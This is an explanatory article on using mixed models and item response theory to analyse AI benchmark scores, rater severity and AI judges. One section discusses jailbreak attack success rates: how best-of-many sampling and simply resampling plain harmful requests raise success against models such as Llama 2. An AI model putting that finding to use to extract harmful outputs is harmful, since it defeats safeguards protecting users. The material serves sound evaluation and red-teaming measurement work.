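# Generalized linear mixed models with Laplace approximation for AI benchmark scores

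## What a mixed model of benchmark scores is

A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) is a regression for outcomes such as pass or fail. It explains each outcome by a sum of effects, treating some as unknown constants and others as draws from a normal distribution. An AI benchmark, which consists of items (questions, tasks or harmful requests) and a rule for scoring responses, produces such outcomes. A mixed model relates each pass or fail to the item and the AI model that responded to it. The sum can also include effects for the wording of the prompt and the human or AI rater who scored the response. Statisticians in other fields have long used these models, but few AI evaluators do, according to *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

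What evaluators usually report is an average, the share of items passed. An invented example shows how an average can mislead:

| AI model | Pass rate on easy items | Pass rate on hard items | Items run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 20 easy, 80 hard | 58% |
| B | 85% | 40% | 80 easy, 20 hard | 76% |

Model A passes 18 of 20 easy items and 40 of 80 hard ones, while model B passes 68 of 80 easy items and 8 of 20 hard ones. A has the higher pass rate on both kinds, but its average is 18 points lower because B ran on an easier set. At these pass rates, A would score 70% and B 62.5% on a set with 50 items of each kind.

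Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, tested ranking by average score in simulations, where the true order of the systems is known. When every system faced every item, the averages reproduced the true order exactly. In a scenario modeled on tests of cybersecurity products, with a third of the results missing and a wide spread of difficulty, the rank correlation with the true order fell to 0.81, and the third-best product had the highest average. A model that estimated difficulty along with ability recovered the whole order. The setup somewhat favored that model, since one weak product faced only easy attacks and the data had been generated from the same equation that was fitted. The simulations are therefore better evidence of how far averages can go wrong than of how often they do.

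Uneven item sets are fairly common, though. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, adds new problems over time. *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a version in which older AI models had run on 713 or 880 problems and newer ones on all 1,055.

### From pass rates to logits

The data form a response matrix, a table with one row per AI model and one column per item, in which each cell holds an outcome. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Stanford AIMS Lab has a matrix of 134 rows and 500 columns. Each row in that matrix stands for an AI model together with its scaffold, the program that gives it tools and retries. A response matrix may have empty cells. Software for mixed models reads the matrix as a long list with one line per response, so empty cells are left out and don't need to be filled in. Leaving them out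 assumes that, once the fit has accounted for the observed data, the reason an outcome is missing doesn't depend on what that outcome would have been.

Effects on a pass rate do not add well, because the rate cannot go below 0 or above 100%. Mixed models for pass/fail data therefore usually work with the logit, the logarithm of the odds p/(1−p). A pass rate of 50% is a logit of 0, 73% is 1, 88% is 2 and 95% is 3. In the example, A leads B by 5 percentage points on easy items and by 10 on hard ones. In logits the two leads are 0.46 and 0.41, nearly the same, and one number for each AI model and one for each kind of item will do. The basic equation is

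logit P(success) = intercept + ability − difficulty

With an intercept of 0.88, abilities of +0.22 for A and −0.22 for B, and difficulties of −1.08 for easy items and +1.08 for hard ones, the mixed model reproduces all four pass rates to within about half a percentage point. The comparison between A and B no longer depends on which items each AI model ran on.

De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues (2011), in *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function*, break the equation into three steps. The effects add up to a logit, the logit is converted into a probability of passing, and a pass or fail is drawn at random with that probability. Because the result is random, an AI model can fail an item it would usually pass without contradicting the equation. The same steps apply to safety tests. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*,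 count a safe response as the success, so ability becomes robustness and difficulty becomes how hard it is to respond safely to the harmful prompt.

### Fixed, random, crossed and nested effects

A fixed effect is an unknown constant that the fit estimates freely. A random effect is a draw from a distribution, usually normal with mean zero, whose variance the fit estimates. Treating effects as random can greatly reduce the number of parameters. In *Random Item IRT Models*, De Boeck (2008) analysed the answers of 316 students to 24 questions about verbal aggression. The fit used 48 parameters when students and questions were both fixed, but only three (a mean and two variances) when both were random.

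Two arguments support treating items as random. Items may come from a larger population, such as all the questions an author could have written to the same brief. Even without such a population, a distribution can express uncertainty about item difficulties before the data come in. De Boeck bases the choice on purpose, with random effects for generalizing to other items or explaining why items differ, and fixed effects for measuring particular items. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI evaluation. It treats items and prompt wordings as random because the conclusions should hold for others that the evaluator might have drawn, and AI models as fixed because evaluators pick them deliberately and rarely want to generalize to a population of AI models. Treating items as random also allows a mixed model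 to estimate generalized accuracy, the expected success on the wider population of similar items.

Effects are crossed when any level of one can occur with any level of the other. Abilities and difficulties are crossed in a benchmark because any AI model can attempt any item. Effects are nested when each level of one belongs to a single level of the other, as when each comprehension question belongs to one reading passage. In *Estimating the Multilevel Rasch Model*, Doran, Bates and colleagues fitted school-test data in which items were grouped within passages and students within classrooms.

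Real data are often only partly crossed. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) set out to separate the effect of the AI model from that of the scaffold in 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified. In principle, any AI model can be run in any scaffold, but 93 of the 111 AI models had run in only one. If that scaffold had also run with no other AI model, the results show only the sum of the two effects. The software still reports an estimate for each, but how it divides the sum depends on the assumed normal distributions.

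The estimated variance of each set of random effects is called a variance component. In De Boeck's questionnaire it was 1.89 for students and 1.28 for questions, so students differed more from one another than questions did. The coin toss adds a third variance, which the logistic curve fixes in advance. De Boeck put it at 2.89, so students accounted for 31% of the total variance, questions for 21% and chance for nearly half. The exact variance of the logistic distribution is π²/3, or about 3.29, which *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses for agent benchmarks. With that value, the students' share would be 29%. These percentages are comparable between studies only if the studies use the same value for the coin toss's variance.

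### Shrinkage

Assuming that effects come from a common distribution pulls their estimates towards the mean, which is called shrinkage. Suppose AI models of average ability pass the average item 80% of the time, and item difficulties have a variance of 1. One item has 1 pass in 2 attempts and another has 100 passes in 200, so both have a raw pass rate of 50%. The mixed model estimates a pass rate of 72% for the first and 51% for the second. Shrinkage is stronger for the first item because it has less data.

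This happens because the fit minimizes the sum of two terms, the misfit between predictions and outcomes and a penalty equal to the squared size of the random effects, in units of their standard deviation. *Fitting generalized linear mixed-effects models using lme4*, by Ly, Christensen and colleagues, describes this criterion for lme4, a widely used R package. Every further attempt adds to the misfit, while the penalty for a given difficulty stays the same. Two attempts are little evidence that an item is unusual, so the penalty keeps its estimate near the average. After 200 attempts, the misfit outweighs the penalty. If the variance component were 0.25 instead of 1, unusual items would be rarer and the estimate for the item with two attempts would rise to 78%.

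Shrinkage keeps an analyst from reading much into a lucky or unlucky pair of attempts. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* relies on it, under the name partial pooling, for combinations with few observations. But shrinkage also makes a truly unusual item look ordinary until enough AI models have tried it.

### The same equation in item response theory

Psychologists reached the same equation through item response theory, the branch of test theory that models each answer to each question instead of the total score. Its simplest model is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It sets the logit of a correct answer equal to the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. The mixed model also has an intercept, which only sets where zero lies on the scale. In the common version of the Rasch model, which Wilson and De Boeck present in a textbook chapter, persons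 are random effects and items are fixed effects. Making the items random too gives the mixed model with crossed effects. Bulut notes that the equation for AI agents on SWE-bench, without the separate terms for AI model, scaffold and task features, is the Rasch model with random persons and random items.

Generalized linear mixed models combine two older methods. Nelder and Wedderburn's generalized linear models (1972) extended regression to outcomes such as counts and pass/fail results. Linear mixed models supplied the random effects, and *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2016) traces them to Henderson and colleagues (1959) and Laird and Ware (1982). The practice of treating items as random came largely from psycholinguistics, where Clark objected in 1973 that researchers were treating the words in an experiment as if no others existed. *Cross-Classification Multilevel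 Logistic Models in Psychometrics* (Van den Noortgate, De Boeck and Meulders, 2003) combined random persons and random items in one logistic model.

Under the Rasch model, an item's difficulty cancels from the ratio of two AI models' odds of passing it. In the example, A's odds of success are about 1.6 times B's on easy items and 1.5 times B's on hard ones, whereas an exact Rasch model would give the same ratio for both. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* also proves that, under the Rasch model, the number of items an AI model passes from a given set contains all the information in the data about its ability. So if the Rasch model holds and every AI model answers every item, ranking by average score gives the same order as ranking by ability. The reason to use a mixed model in that case must be something other than the ranking, such as its treatment of uncertainty or its variance components.

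Items may also differ in how sharply they separate strong from weak AI models. The two-parameter form of item response theory, which Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, trace to Lord in 1952 and Birnbaum in 1968, gives each item a discrimination for this:

logit P(success) = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

Suppose one AI model's ability is one logit above an item's difficulty and another's is one logit below. If the item's discrimination is 1, the models pass it 73% and 27% of the time. With a discrimination of 3, the rates are 95% and 5%, and with 0.3 they are only 57% and 43%. A very low discrimination can be a sign of a faulty item, because Hofmann and colleagues found that many such items had wrong answer keys or other labelling errors.

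The two-parameter form is not a GLMM, because it multiplies two unknowns, discrimination and ability, and a GLMM can only add them. Standard mixed-model software therefore cannot fit it. How much is lost by using the Rasch model instead depends on the data. On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut found that the two-parameter form fitted clearly better, but its ability estimates correlated 0.995 with those from the Rasch model, so the Rasch model was good enough for ranking those runs. The better fit might well matter for predicting the outcome on a particular item.

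### The marginal likelihood

To fit a mixed model, a program must estimate the intercept and the variance components while the abilities and difficulties are themselves unknown. It does so through the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data after averaging over all values of the random effects. For any trial intercept and variances, one takes every possible combination of abilities and difficulties, works out how probable the observed passes and fails would be under it, and weights the result by how probable the combination is. In symbols, with u for all the random effects together and φ for their normal density:

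L(intercept, variances) = ∫ P(data | u) φ(u) du

The maximum likelihood estimates are the values that make L largest.

The integral has no closed formula, even with a single random effect. Each pass contributes a factor 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the logit, and no combination of standard functions gives the area under a product of such factors and a normal curve. If the outcomes were continuous with normal errors, the integral would have a formula, because a product of normal curves is proportional to another normal curve. In the shrinkage example, the average item has a pass rate of 80%, but the pass rate averaged over all items is about 76%, because hard items fall further below 80% than easy items rise above it. A computer has to calculate the 76% numerically.

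One such sum is quick to compute. With only one set of random effects, such as items, the integral splits into one-dimensional integrals, one per item, as Ly and colleagues show. Crossed effects prevent this split because each response depends on both an ability and a difficulty, and each AI model answers many items. A Rasch model with random effects for Bulut's 166 runs and 500 tasks has a single integral over 666 dimensions. A grid with only five values per effect would have about 10^465 points.

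This obstacle held the method back for a long time. According to *Whither PQL?*, a review of early fitting methods, the only commercial program for such models for years was EGRET, which handled clustered yes/no outcomes with a single random intercept per cluster. Current software mostly avoids computing the exact integral. By default, lme4 uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the function being integrated with a normal curve fitted at its peak.

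## Deciding what quantity the score should estimate

Before fitting a mixed model, an evaluator must decide what quantity to estimate. A pass rate of 70% can describe performance on the items in a benchmark, or estimate performance on a much larger set of similar items, most of which nobody has written. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the report behind NIST's February announcement.

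Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are both defined using p, the probability that an AI model passes a given item on a single run. p is often strictly between 0 and 1 because AI models usually sample their answers, so they may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. Benchmark accuracy is the average of p over the items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is the average over the population of items that the benchmark represents. If the items are a random sample from that population and each has the same number of runs, the share of all runs passed is an unbiased estimate of both quantities, but its likely error is different for each.

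### Two standard errors for one average

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write out the sampling variance for each target. With N items and R runs per item,

variance around benchmark accuracy = W / (N × R)

variance around generalized accuracy = (B + W/R) / N

Here W is the average of p(1 − p), the noise between runs of the same item, and B is the variance of p between items. Adding items reduces both parts of the variance, but adding runs per item reduces only the part that comes from W.

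*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme case in which an AI model always passes half the items and never passes the other half. With 100 items, every repeat of the evaluation gives exactly 50%, so the standard error for benchmark accuracy is zero. The textbook formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √N, gives 5 percentage points, which is correct for generalized accuracy because another draw of 100 items could easily have contained 45 or 55 that the AI model can solve.

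The same holds to a lesser degree for ordinary data. With one run per item, the textbook formula gives a standard error that is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, as NIST also points out. A proper standard error for benchmark accuracy requires at least two runs of each item, because an evaluator can't separate B from W with single runs.

Zhou and colleagues ran 16 AI models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, five times per problem under each of two prompts. About 80% of the time, a model passed all five runs of a problem or failed all five. Treating the 495 runs per prompt as independent gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for accuracy on new problems (generalized accuracy) and about twice as wide as it should be for accuracy on these 99 (benchmark accuracy). For a model with a 60% pass rate and the median amount of clustering in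 their data, it gives a standard error of 2.2 points, when the correct values are 4.4 for generalized accuracy and 1.1 for benchmark accuracy. Running each problem an unlimited number of times instead of once would narrow the interval for generalized accuracy by only 14% for the median model. This reduction depends on the sampling temperature, which was a low 0.3 for most of the models, because more random sampling would leave more noise for repeated runs to remove.

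The right target depends on the claim. Ye recommends accuracy on the fixed benchmark for reporting results on a published test, comparing two AI models on the same problems, or auditing an item bank, because anyone repeating the work would use the same items. When the items stand in for a kind of task, the target is generalized accuracy, which NIST says evaluators often want. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of skill in language teaching, takes this second approach, treating its 1,000 tasks as draws from a hypothetical population. It adds a between-task part and a within-task part to get the standard error.

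The formula for generalized accuracy assumes that items are randomly sampled from a hypothetical population, but benchmark developers rarely sample at random. Zhou and colleagues took the newest problems available, and they call the population interpretation of their own results an idealization. The wider interval accounts for chance variation in which similar items were selected, but not for the possibility that next year's problems will be of a different kind, so it is better read as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

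When two AI models answer the same items, B in the second formula becomes the variance between items of the *difference* in their success probabilities. This is usually smaller than the variance for either model alone, since hard items tend to be hard for both. Even with this smaller variance, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard at the 95% level. An AI model can therefore clearly lead on a benchmark without good evidence that it is better at tasks of that kind.

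### When the raw average is enough

A short derivation shows why, in a complete response matrix with one response per cell, Rasch abilities rank AI models exactly as their totals do. Write θ for an AI model's ability, b for an item's difficulty (with the intercept absorbed into it) and y for the outcome, 1 or 0. The log-likelihood of one AI model's responses is a sum over items:

ℓ(θ) = Σ [ y(θ − b) − log(1 + e^(θ − b)) ]

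Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives the score equation:

Σ y = Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The left side is the number of items passed, and the right side is the number an AI model of ability θ would pass on average. The right side rises with θ, and in a complete matrix it is the same function for every AI model because all of them face the same items. A higher total therefore always gives a higher estimated ability, and two AI models with equal totals get equal estimates no matter which items they passed. Treating abilities as random adds the term θ/σ² to the right side, where σ² is the variance of ability. That term also rises with θ, so shrinkage pulls the estimates together but doesn't reorder them.

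This derivation doesn't assume that the Rasch form is true. The fitted ranking matches the ranking by totals even when the data badly violate that form, so agreement between the two rankings isn't evidence for either one.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof of the converse, that if the total contains everything the responses reveal about ability, the Rasch form must hold. If two response patterns differ only in that one has a pass on item 1 and a fail on item 2, and the other has the reverse, their totals are equal, so the ratio of their probabilities cannot depend on ability. That ratio is the odds of passing item 1 divided by the odds of passing item 2. The two items' logits therefore differ by the same amount at every ability, which means the items differ only in difficulty. Treating a mean score as a full summary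 of an AI model's performance thus in effect assumes the Rasch form. The paper uses this assumption to flag items that break its predictions, such as items that stronger AI models tend to fail. Experts who reviewed the flagged items on nine benchmarks found real faults in up to 84% of them.

Ability and raw score can rank AI models differently when items differ in discrimination. In the two-parameter form, the score equation multiplies each outcome by the item's discrimination, so the ranking follows a weighted total. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) has an example of two AI models that both score 83.3% but get clearly different abilities, the higher one going to the AI model that did better on the harder items. That AI model got extra credit because the harder items in the example were also more discriminating. Difficulty itself earns no extra credit, since it doesn't appear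 on the left side of the score equation in either form.

In practice, even the weighted ranking may stay close to the raw one. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, fitted a two-parameter model to partial-credit scores on 820 reasoning problems, and the resulting abilities correlated at about 0.986 with the raw means. They justify the model on other grounds, including how it handles missing data. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting returned no usable answer in 2.3% of attempts, which pushed its raw mean below that of the next-highest setting. When they treated those attempts as missing, the highest setting scored higher.

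Whether the failed attempts should have been left out again depends on what the score should estimate. Patel and colleagues attribute the failures to infrastructure, but they also note that longer chains of reasoning cause more time-outs. If hard problems cause longer reasoning, the missing attempts are not a random subset. Someone deciding whether to deploy the system may well want to count a time-out as a failure, since a user would get no answer. The evaluator has to choose whether to code time-outs as missing or as failures, and the mixed model can handle either.

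Besides handling empty cells and splitting the variance, a mixed model can adjust for covariates such as an item's subject or language. It can also estimate uncertainty more precisely. In NIST's data on 22 AI models, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than averaging did, but it required more assumptions.

### From ability back to accuracy

Few readers of an evaluation think in logits, so the evaluator usually has to convert an ability back into a pass rate. For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator computes the fitted probability for each item in the benchmark and averages these probabilities. If abilities are fixed effects and the matrix is complete, the score equation guarantees that the result equals the raw average.

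Generalized accuracy averages the probability of success over the whole distribution of item difficulty. Converting the ability directly to a probability is a shortcut that treats every item as having the mean difficulty. If an AI model's ability is 1 logit above the mean difficulty and difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5, the model succeeds 73% of the time on an item of average difficulty. It succeeds less often over all items, because hard items lower the average more than easy ones raise it.

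Instead of computing the exact average numerically, Duan, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of Group Means in Generalized Linear Mixed Models*, use a standard approximation from Zeger and colleagues (1988):

logit(generalized accuracy) ≈ (ability − mean difficulty) / √(1 + 0.346 × variance of difficulty)

In the example, the variance is 2.25, the square root is 1.33, and the logit shrinks from 1 to 0.75, giving a generalized accuracy of about 68%. Numerical integration gives 67.1%. The approximation works because the logistic curve closely resembles the cumulative curve of a normal distribution, and the average of a cumulative normal curve over normally distributed shifts has an exact formula of this form. The number 0.346 is the square of 16√3/(15π), the factor that lines up the two curves.

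Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, tested the shortcut of setting the hospital effect to zero in simulations of patients grouped by hospital. They fitted mixed models to 20 hospitals at a time and predicted outcomes at others. They assessed the predictions by their calibration slope, which is 1 for good predictions and below 1 for predictions that are too extreme. When differences between hospitals made up 30% of the variance, the shortcut gave a slope of 0.79, compared with 0.98 for proper averaging over the hospital effect and 0.96 for the approximation. The shortcut can do worse on benchmarks, since a standard deviation of 1.5 between items corresponds to 41% of the variance on the same measure.

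One method from Duan and colleagues computes a confidence interval for the logit of the averaged rate, then converts the endpoints back to rates, so neither can fall outside 0 to 100%.

The raw average is tied to the benchmark's mix of items, but an evaluator can also use the fitted model to average over a different mix. For example, the mix could include more hard items if the evaluator expects users to bring harder problems.

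At low rates the conversion matters more and the approximation is less reliable. Suppose an attack has a 0.67% chance of success on a typical harmful prompt (a logit of −5), and the logits again have a standard deviation of 1.5 across prompts. The average success rate over all prompts is then 1.8%, nearly three times the typical rate, because a minority of vulnerable prompts accounts for most of the successes. The approximation gives 2.3%, which is too high by a quarter. Numerical integration takes a fraction of a second and is the more reliable choice for safety data.

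### Attack success rates

Red-teaming also requires a decision about how many attempts to count, because attackers seldom stop after one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. They want evaluators to begin with a threat model that specifies what counts as a success, which population of harmful requests is of interest and what the attacker can do, including the number of attempts. The population plays the same role here as in generalized accuracy.

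Huang and colleagues published a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, a Meta AI model from 2023, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the 31% attack, the experimenters judged one response per harmful request. For the 89% attack, they generated 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and judged the most promising one. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response among 392 is 98%. The gap between 89% and 31% is therefore weak evidence about which attack is stronger.

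Chouldechova and colleagues then ran 100 harmful requests, sampling 49 responses to each under every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for at least one success in 49 rose as sampling became more random. They also resampled plain requests, with no attack, 50 times each at a high temperature and got a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study, also scored on about 50 attempts, had reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is only a rough guide, but there is little evidence that an attack helps if its success rate isn't clearly higher than that of repeating the plain request.

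Two success rates can measure different things even when they come from equal numbers of attempts. One evaluator may report the rate for the single prompt template that works best across all requests, while another may count a request as broken if any template works on it. The second rate can never be lower than the first, yet papers have called both "Top-1". Comparing categories of harm is also risky, because a higher rate for adult content than for crime may mean only that the adult-content prompts were milder. A mixed model with a term for category would reproduce that difference. Judges may also make more errors on one AI model's responses than on another's, which distorts low rates most.

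The one-shot rate is not enough to work out the rate for several attempts. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in K attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, and the overall rate is the average of this over prompts. The average depends on how p varies, as three invented sets of 100 prompts show:

| Success probability per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
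|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 prompts at 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10 prompts at 10%, 90 at zero | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 1 prompt at 100%, 99 at zero | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given average success rate on a single attempt, variation between prompts can only lower the chance of at least one success over repeated attempts. This explains what Chouldechova and colleagues saw at higher temperatures, where many prompts became less likely to succeed on a single attempt, but others went from almost no chance to a small one. A small chance on each attempt gives a much larger chance of at least one success in 49 attempts.

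Which of two attacks ranks higher can depend on the number of attempts allowed. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher rate at 15 attempts. To extrapolate to more attempts, they model the variation between prompts with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. From 100 attempts per prompt, they predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline.

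A mixed model allows the same calculation with a normal distribution of logits in place of the beta distribution. The evaluator averages 1 − (1 − p)^K over the fitted distribution, just as for generalized accuracy. With either distribution, the result depends heavily on the assumed shape. Ye proves that n runs per item determine only the first n moments of the distribution of p. That is enough to estimate the rate for up to n attempts without assuming any shape, but for many more attempts than n, the data alone give only a useful lower bound. A prompt with no successes in 100 attempts may have a success probability of zero or of 0.1%, and at 0.1% it would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts 63% of the time. Feng and colleagues' accuracy is evidence that the beta distribution suited the attacks they tested. For a new attack, an evaluator who reports a rate for more attempts than were run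 should name the assumed distribution and, if possible, check the rate by running the full number of attempts on a few prompts.

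## Writing the model: items, prompts, raters and repeated runs

The basic equation has an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each item. Most evaluations have other sources of variation. The evaluator may word the prompt in several ways, run each item several times and have several raters score the responses. Each source adds a term to the equation, and estimating that term requires a particular kind of data.

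### Prompt templates

A prompt template, the wording or attack format in which an item is presented, shifts the logit of every item that uses it:

logit P(success) = intercept + ability − difficulty + template

To estimate the shift, the evaluator has to present the same items in at least two templates, or assign items to templates at random. If one template had only algebra questions and another only geometry questions, the estimated template effect would include the difference in difficulty between the two subjects.

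In this equation a template helps or hurts every AI model equally, so changing the template cannot change how the AI models rank. Adding an interaction between AI model and template allows the effect to differ, which matters if, for example, asking for a particular answer format lowers one AI model's scores but not another's. One run of each item is enough to estimate this interaction because every pairing of AI model and template covers many items.

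Items can also interact with templates. In Zhang and colleagues' safety study, the "template" is the language of a harmful prompt, and the statistical model has a term for each prompt in each language and another for each AI model in each language. The prompt-by-language terms create an ambiguity, because if every prompt is harder to refuse in Swahili, the added difficulty could be assigned either to Swahili or to the individual prompts. Zhang and colleagues resolve this by choosing the 40 prompts that behave most alike across languages as anchors and holding their prompt-by-language terms close to zero. A mixed model instead relies on the assumption that the prompt-by-language terms have a mean of zero.

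### Repeated runs

An AI model may do better on an item than its ability and the item's difficulty would suggest, perhaps because the item was in its training data. The interaction between AI model and item captures this, but a single run of each AI model on each item isn't enough to separate it from chance.

Suppose ability and difficulty together predict a logit of 0. Without an interaction, every such cell has a 50% chance of a pass. With a normally distributed interaction that has a standard deviation of 2, some cells have a 90% chance and others 10%, but a single run of a randomly chosen cell still passes half the time. The difference appears only on a second run, because two runs of the same cell agree 50% of the time without the interaction and 70% of the time with it.

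Averaging over an interaction with variance v divides the other effects by about √(1 + 0.346v), by the same approximation used earlier for generalized accuracy. With single runs, an interaction of variance 1 looks almost the same as no interaction with all other effects 14% smaller. The averaged curve isn't exactly logistic, so software may still return a variance for the interaction, but that estimate depends on a tiny difference in the curve's shape. It is better to leave the term out and accept a slightly compressed scale.

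Single runs can also hide real structure. Zhang and colleagues simulated safety results from a single underlying trait. With one run per prompt, the first principal component, the best single summary of the matrix, accounted for only 24% of the variance. It accounted for 73% with ten runs, the number they used, and more than 85% with thirty.

With repeated runs, it is a mistake to leave out the interaction between item and AI model, which captures how each item favours one AI model over another. A thousand rows from 20 runs of 50 items contain only 50 items, but without the interaction the extra runs are treated as new evidence about the difference between AI models. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which compares two conditions on the same coding tasks, gives each task its own deviation from the average effect for this reason. Without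 those deviations, the effect would be tested only against the variation between runs, a fault known as pseudo-replication.

Repeated runs can enter the data as separate rows or as a count of successes. If k of R runs succeed, and all have the same probability p of success, the probability of the rows is p^k(1 − p)^(R − k). The probability of the count is the same expression multiplied by the number of orders in which k successes can occur. That number doesn't depend on p, so both forms give the same estimates. Counts are much faster to fit, but they work only if the runs counted together share every predictor. If the rater or the sampling temperature differs between runs, the evaluator needs either separate rows or a separate count for each combination. The two forms give different values of AIC, a common measure of fit, so an evaluator who compares equations by AIC should use the same form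 for all of them.

### Rater severity

A rater can be a person or an AI judge, and some raters are stricter than others. Suppose each response has a quality, equal to the logit from the rest of the equation plus random noise from a logistic distribution, and a rater passes it if the quality exceeds that rater's threshold. The chance of a pass is then 1/(1 + e^−(logit − threshold)). The threshold is the rater's severity, and it is subtracted from the logit just as difficulty is. A rater who is one logit stricter than average passes 27% of the responses that an average rater passes half the time, and 87% of those that an average rater passes 95% of the time.

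Psychometricians know this equation as the many-facet Rasch model, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) traces to Linacre in 1989. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it for ratings with several grades:

log [P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)] = quality − item difficulty − severity − threshold k

With only two grades, fail and pass, the single threshold merges with the intercept, and the result is a mixed model with a term for raters. Sachdeva and Boudol applied the equation to AI models that rated social media comments for hatefulness. They fixed the comments' scores and the survey questions' difficulties at values estimated from human ratings, which put the AI raters' severities on the human scale. Across 33 AI models, severity correlated at 0.52 with a general index of capability, so more capable models tended to require more before they called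 a comment hateful. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) instead uses separate fits for people and AI raters, which give each group its own zero point.

In several recent studies, every AI rater scored the same material, so raters and responses are fully crossed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found the largest differences in severity. It had 12 AI judges score 977 Portuguese exam essays three times each, and the most lenient and the strictest judge were 219 points apart on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All 12 still correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. Running the same judge repeatedly doesn't reveal the shift either. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores of the same output varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs of one judge.

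A judge's severity also doesn't average out over items. *CyclicJudge* (2026) splits score variance into parts for the scenario, the generated response and the judge. With one judge and one response per scenario, the judge's offset made up more than 94% of the variance of the overall score on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. More scenarios would have reduced the other parts, but the same judge would still have shifted every score.

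### When severity is not constant

An AI rater is an AI model with a grading prompt, so changing the prompt may change how it grades. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested this on seven AI judges of summaries, dialogues, chatbot responses and images. They gave each judge its original grading prompt and three versions with small edits: typing errors, extra line breaks, or synonyms for a few words. They then fitted a graded response model, which is related to the many-facet Rasch model. In their model, each version of the prompt has its own thresholds and discrimination, while the quality of a response stays the same across versions.

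To measure consistency, they first compute how much the estimated quality varies among responses that received the same rating. They call the judge consistent if the standard deviation of this spread across versions of the prompt is less than 10% of its mean. They also require that at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality reflect real differences rather than estimation error.

No judge met both standards on every criterion. On text the inconsistency was mostly below 30%, but on images it ranged from 16% to 132%. The second measure was high on images, between 0.80 and 0.96, so a judge can separate good images from bad ones precisely and still use its scale differently after a trivial edit. More detailed instructions combined with step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4o's inconsistency on the naturalness of dialogue from 28% to 1%, but adding the reasoning step to the detailed instructions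 raised GPT-4o-mini's from 21% to 47%.

Choi and colleagues also compared the judges with people. The gap in estimated quality between the best-rated and worst-rated responses was nearly always wider for the judge, and up to 4.4 times as wide for some image criteria. The distance between the judge's whole distribution of quality and the human one depended more on the task than on the judge. Neither result is an estimate of severity, because each fit assumes that quality has a mean of zero. If a judge is uniformly lenient, that leniency will appear mainly in the thresholds, which these comparisons leave out.

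A severity term also assumes that a rater is equally strict with every response, but a rater's judgement can depend on the tone of the response. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested AI judges that choose the better of two answers, including eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical one from 99% to 42%. A rater may also favour an AI model from its own family. To detect this, *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute paper with simulated examples, includes an interaction between rater and AI model. Strictness can also drift, so *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) adds a random effect for each batch of items that an AI judge scores together and a term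 for the first item in a batch.

No such term can detect a bias that all raters share. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated three AI raters scoring 120 short texts, with a shared bias that raised scores by 0.23 points, on a scale from 0 to 5, for each standard deviation of length. The variance components and the usual measures of agreement with human raters looked good, and the bias appeared only when Kishore regressed the gap between AI and human scores on length.

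### Three raters are not three trials

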